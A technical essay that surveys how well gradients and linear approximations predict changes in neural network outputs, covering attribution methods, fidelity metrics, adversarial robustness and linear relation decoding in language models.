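People who want to explain a classifier's decision often ask how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to a logit S(x). One answer is the amount by which the logit drops without that feature. A network needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one usually means setting it to zero. This changes feature i by −xᵢ, and the first-order prediction is

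S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

The gradient × input method multiplies a feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. The product is the feature's attribution, its share of the credit for the output. The predicted effect of removing several features is the sum of their attributions.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to show why multiplying the gradient by the input matters. Someone puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, and their future capital is 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so an extra dollar adds more there, but the first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000.

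Saturation causes the same errors in gradient × input as in attribution patching. The network 2 · tanh(0.5x) outputs 0.924 at x = 1. Gradient × input predicts that setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.786, which is 15 percent too little. At x = 6, where tanh is almost flat, it predicts a drop of 0.06, but the output falls by 1.99. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the extreme case, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part, gradient × input gives the input no credit, although the output depends on it entirely. Integrated gradients avoids this problem.

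### Removing more features at once

Ancona and colleagues call their test Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their attributions add up to the drop in output when all n are set to zero. Occlusion-1, which measures the effect of removing each feature separately, satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. Integrated gradients satisfies Sensitivity-n when n is the total number of features.

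Interactions between features make it hard to satisfy the test for every n. If the output is x₁ · x₂ and both features are 1, removing either feature or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Gradient × input assigns 1 to each feature, which is correct for removing one, but the sum of 2 is twice the actual change when both are removed. Assigning 0.5 to each gives the correct sum for removing both, but only half the actual change for removing one.

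Ancona and colleagues state that all their methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that any nonlinear model has two features that interact, which isn't quite true. The function |x₁| + |x₂| is nonlinear, but its features don't interact, and gradient × input exactly predicts the effect of removing either or both. Satisfying Sensitivity-n for every n is therefore evidence that features act separately, which is a weaker condition than linearity.

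Real networks rarely satisfy the equality, so Ancona and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between the summed attributions of the removed features and the actual drop in output. They removed 100 random sets of n features from each input and averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs, with n ranging from 1 to about 80 percent of the features.

The results depended strongly on the network. In a shallow, fully connected film-review classifier, the correlation was close to 1 for every method at almost every n, so each word contributed nearly independently of its context. In a fully connected MNIST network with tanh units, gradient × input matched Occlusion-1 better than the other gradient methods did. In Inception V3, a much larger ImageNet classifier, all the gradient methods predicted even the sign of an effect poorly.

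The best method also changed with n. The correlation for Occlusion-1 fell steadily as n grew in every experiment, because it measures effects one at a time and so misses interactions. Integrated gradients was better suited to large sets.

Like any correlation, this one doesn't show whether the predicted drops are the right size.

### Squared error instead of correlation

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error, which they call infidelity:

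infidelity = average over I of ( Φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )².

Here I is the amount subtracted from the input, drawn from a chosen distribution, and Φ is the list of attributions per unit of input. If Φ is the gradient, the expression inside the large brackets is the remainder of the first-order approximation, so infidelity is the mean squared remainder.

Correlation and infidelity can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose that three removals lower the output by 2, 4 and 6.

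| Predicted drops | Correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60 | 1 | 1,512 |
| 5, 3, 4 | −0.5 | 4.7 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Undefined | 18.7 |

The predictions in the top row rank the removals correctly, but their error is far larger than the error from predicting no change. The predictions in the middle row are about the right size but useless for ranking the removals.

For a given distribution of perturbations, the Φ with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit of the output changes to the perturbations. If each perturbation changes a single feature by a tiny amount, the best Φ approaches the gradient. For larger changes, other values of Φ do better, as the following scores show (lower is better). Yeh and colleagues perturbed the images in this test by removing square patches.

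| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| SHAP (averages a feature's effect over many subsets of the others) | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Least-squares fit to square patches | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The test favors the fitted attributions because it uses the kind of perturbation they were fitted to. When Yeh and colleagues switched to the perturbations that define SHAP, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore treats the distribution of perturbations as part of the measure. Ancona and colleagues removed scattered pixels, while Yeh and colleagues removed squares, and this difference alone could change which method scores best.

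The scores are in squared units of the output, so the low values for ImageNet don't mean that gradients work better there. The table also has no score for predicting no change, so it can't show whether gradient × input does better than that.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at several noisy copies of an image, lowered infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 in a separate MNIST comparison. The average may describe the surrounding region better than the gradient at one point. It may also just be smaller, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. Smaller predictions have a lower squared error if the original ones were too large.

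### Are images with missing pixels a fair test?

A common objection to these tests is that removing features creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A pixel is "removed" by setting it to zero, which is itself an ordinary pixel value. Ancona and colleagues scaled their MNIST images so that the background is −1 and a pen stroke is 1, so a removed pixel turns mid-grey. The network wasn't trained on digits covered in grey specks, so there is no reason to expect it to respond to them sensibly.

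Yeh and colleagues raise a different problem with removing scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels contain almost the same information, so removing a random subset loses little of it. They therefore removed squares instead.

How much these objections matter depends on what the test is for. It is a fair test of the first-order approximation, because the network gives an output for the specked image that can be compared with the gradient's prediction. But a failure on the specked image doesn't show that the gradient would also fail for a change from one realistic image to another, and it is weak evidence about which pixels the classifier relies on in normal use.

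A more realistic replacement is to fill a patch with many plausible contents and average the outputs, but Ancona and colleagues describe this as extremely slow and only marginally better than using a fixed value. Fading the pixels towards zero in steps is a check that takes less computation. If the prediction is accurate at first and fails only near the end, the gradient correctly described how the output changes close to the original image.

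### The largest error near an input

Some uses of gradients need a limit on the linear approximation's error that holds for every small change to the input. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, too small for people to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers find these perturbations by following the gradient of the loss, and adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on the perturbed images.

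Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the local linearity measure as the largest gap between the loss ℓ and its first-order prediction:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x) |,

where δ may change each pixel by at most ε. It follows that no allowed perturbation can change the loss by more than |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ. If the gradient predicts little change and γ is small, the network is safe from all perturbations of that size. In practice, a search by gradient steps finds γ, so the measured value may be too low.

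Qin and colleagues measured γ for CIFAR-10 networks after adversarial training with attacks of different strengths. Each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by up to 8.

| Attack steps during training | Approximate γ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
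| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

Training against weak attacks produced a jagged loss surface with misleading gradients, so one or two gradient steps failed to find a harmful perturbation even though many existed. This problem was almost impossible to detect from accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

Qin and colleagues then added γ to the training objective, along with a penalty on the predicted change |δ · ∇ℓ(x)|. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 units per pixel, this method had 47.0 percent accuracy under attack and 72.7 percent on clean images, compared with 39.7 and 69.2 percent for adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36, because finding γ took only 2 steps, while the attack used in adversarial training took 30. With changes of up to 16 units, accuracy under attack was about 6 percent for both methods, and clean accuracy was 13 points lower than with adversarial training.

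A smaller γ doesn't necessarily mean a smaller relative error, because γ can also shrink when the loss becomes flatter. A constant loss, for example, has a γ of zero. For cross-entropy, Qin and colleagues show that the predicted change is at most about √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the right class, if higher-order errors are negligible. With γ = 0.1 and p near 1, this bound is about 0.45. Lowering γ therefore makes the loss flatter as well as closer to linear, as robustness requires.

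Later work supports the link between robustness and linearity. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes the same gap to stop fast adversarial training from suddenly losing its robustness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured a related error on 10,000 ImageNet images and found it about 100 times smaller in two robustly trained models than in an ordinary one. This error is squared, so the typical gap was about 10 times smaller.

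### Linear maps from subjects to answers

Language models take words as input, and there is no small change from one word to another. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, therefore linearized from a hidden state. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation vector at the end of the name in some middle layer, and F(s) the final hidden state, from which the model produces "trumpet". The first-order approximation around a starting subject s₀ is

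F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W (s − s₀) = W s + b,

where W is the Jacobian of F at s₀. If the model looks up instruments in a nearly linear way, the same W and b should also give the right output for Cat Stevens.

Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight subjects for each relation, then multiplied W by a constant β, chosen once per model. They tested the map on new subjects by checking whether its most likely next token matched the model's. The tests covered 47 relations, including facts, word forms and common knowledge, and used only examples that the model answered correctly.

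For almost half the relations, the map matched GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on more than 60 percent of subjects. A linear regression fitted to the same eight examples did worse, presumably because a Jacobian contains much more information than one input and its output. For company CEOs, no linear method matched more than 6 percent of the answers, although GPT-J knew the CEOs of 69 companies. The worst results tended to be for relations whose answers are names of people or companies.

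The map was also useful for choosing interventions. To change "trumpet" to "guitar", Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse of W to calculate a change in s, then ran the real model with the altered s. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the map predicted answers correctly, though the settings were chosen to favour the edits. An edit only has to make the intended answer the most likely one, so it can succeed even if the predicted hidden state is inaccurate.

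For GPT-J, β was 2.25, which suggests that the raw Jacobian predicted less than half of the change needed. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to layer normalization, which rescales activations and so stops changes in their size from passing through. Another possible cause is that the eight Jacobians differ, so averaging them shrinks W. The model is also already confident at the starting subjects, so its response there may be flat, like a sigmoid far from zero.

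The rescaled map still doesn't predict magnitude accurately. The formula βWs + b multiplies all of Ws by β, including the starting subject's part, so for a single example it no longer reproduces F(s₀). The test still counts a prediction as correct if the top token is right. The results are therefore good evidence that W often gives a useful direction, but they provide little evidence about the size of the change.

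### Reconstructing an output is not predicting a change

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports a much smaller error. For models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, Golden computed a matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's output embedding with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit precision.

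Golden obtains these matrices by treating some terms as constants when computing derivatives: the attention weights, the divisors in the normalization layers, and the nonlinear factors in the activation functions. The remaining chain of multiplications is linear in the input and gives the original output at the original input.

The Swish activation function, x · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid, shows why Golden's method doesn't predict changes in the output. At x = 2, σ is 0.881, and the method treats it as a constant.

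| | Slope | Slope × input at x = 2 | Change in output from x = 2 to x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.881 | 1.762 | −0.881 |
| Ordinary derivative | 1.091 | 2.182 | −1.091 |
| Actual function | – | 1.762 | −1.031 |

Multiplying the frozen slope by the input reproduces the output exactly, which the ordinary derivative doesn't do. But the ordinary derivative predicts the change better, with an error of 6 percent instead of 15 percent, because it includes the effect of x on σ.

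Reconstruction at one input is a weak test because, for any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix y xᵀ / ‖x‖² maps x to y exactly, whatever the function does elsewhere. Golden states that the near-exactness doesn't extend to the neighbourhood of the input and that every new sequence needs new matrices. A later version of the paper is titled *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, which doesn't use the word "locally". The matrices may still help in studying how a model produced one particular output, but testing them as predictions would require applying them to a different input.

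ReLU networks without biases are an exception. Scaling the input towards zero doesn't switch any unit on or off, so multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input gives the exact output. The Jacobian also predicts exactly how the output changes when the input moves within its activation region.

### Lines fitted to the whole dataset

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) defines a network's linearity score as the R² of a linear model fitted to the network's outputs across a dataset. The score measures how well a single linear model approximates the network on all of those inputs, whereas a first-order approximation uses a different slope at each input.

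Local and global linearity can each occur without the other. Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy samples of x · sin(x) between −4 and 4. The network's linearity score was −0.01, because the curve is symmetric and the best-fitting line is flat. But the derivative of the underlying curve at x = 1 predicts the effect of a step of 0.1 to within 0.5 percent. In contrast, a straight line fits x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) almost perfectly, but the function's slope swings between −9 and 11, so the derivative at one point doesn't reliably predict the effect of a step of 0.1.

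*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives the best linear fit to a network with one hidden layer when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The derivation uses Stein's lemma, which implies that the slope of the fit is the average of the network's gradient over the inputs. The fitted slope can therefore be small even where local slopes are large, because positive and negative slopes cancel in the average.

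A high linearity score doesn't mean the linear model predicts the real data well either. On medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear model of the network had a score of 0.92 but explained only 67 percent of the variance in the real costs. The network explained 87 percent, and a linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78 percent. The score also depends on the inputs. For a network that predicts California house prices, the score was about 0.65 in middle-income areas and 0.29 in the poorest tenth.

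Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, use the whole dataset to measure how far local approximations reach. Their coefficient is

√( average of Tr(J Σₓ Jᵀ) / Tr(Σ_f) ),

where Σₓ and Σ_f are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The numerator is the size of the output change that the local slopes predict for an input change of typical size, and the denominator is how much the outputs really vary. The coefficient is 1 for a linear function. For x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) it is about 7, so it detects the steep local slopes that R² misses.

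If the coefficient is 7, the first-order prediction of the output change over a typical distance between inputs is about seven times larger than the outputs' range, so it must fail well before that distance. In randomly initialized, fully connected networks, the coefficient closely matched a direct measurement of how small a step had to be for the linear prediction to stay within a set tolerance.

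The coefficient grows exponentially with depth. In wide networks with batch normalization, each ReLU layer multiplies it by about 1.21, so it reaches about 9,900 after 48 layers. Philipp and Carbonell found that networks needed a starting value between about 1 and 3 to reach the lowest test error. Some networks with very high values still fitted their training data, but they generalized poorly, and tiny changes to the test inputs raised their error.
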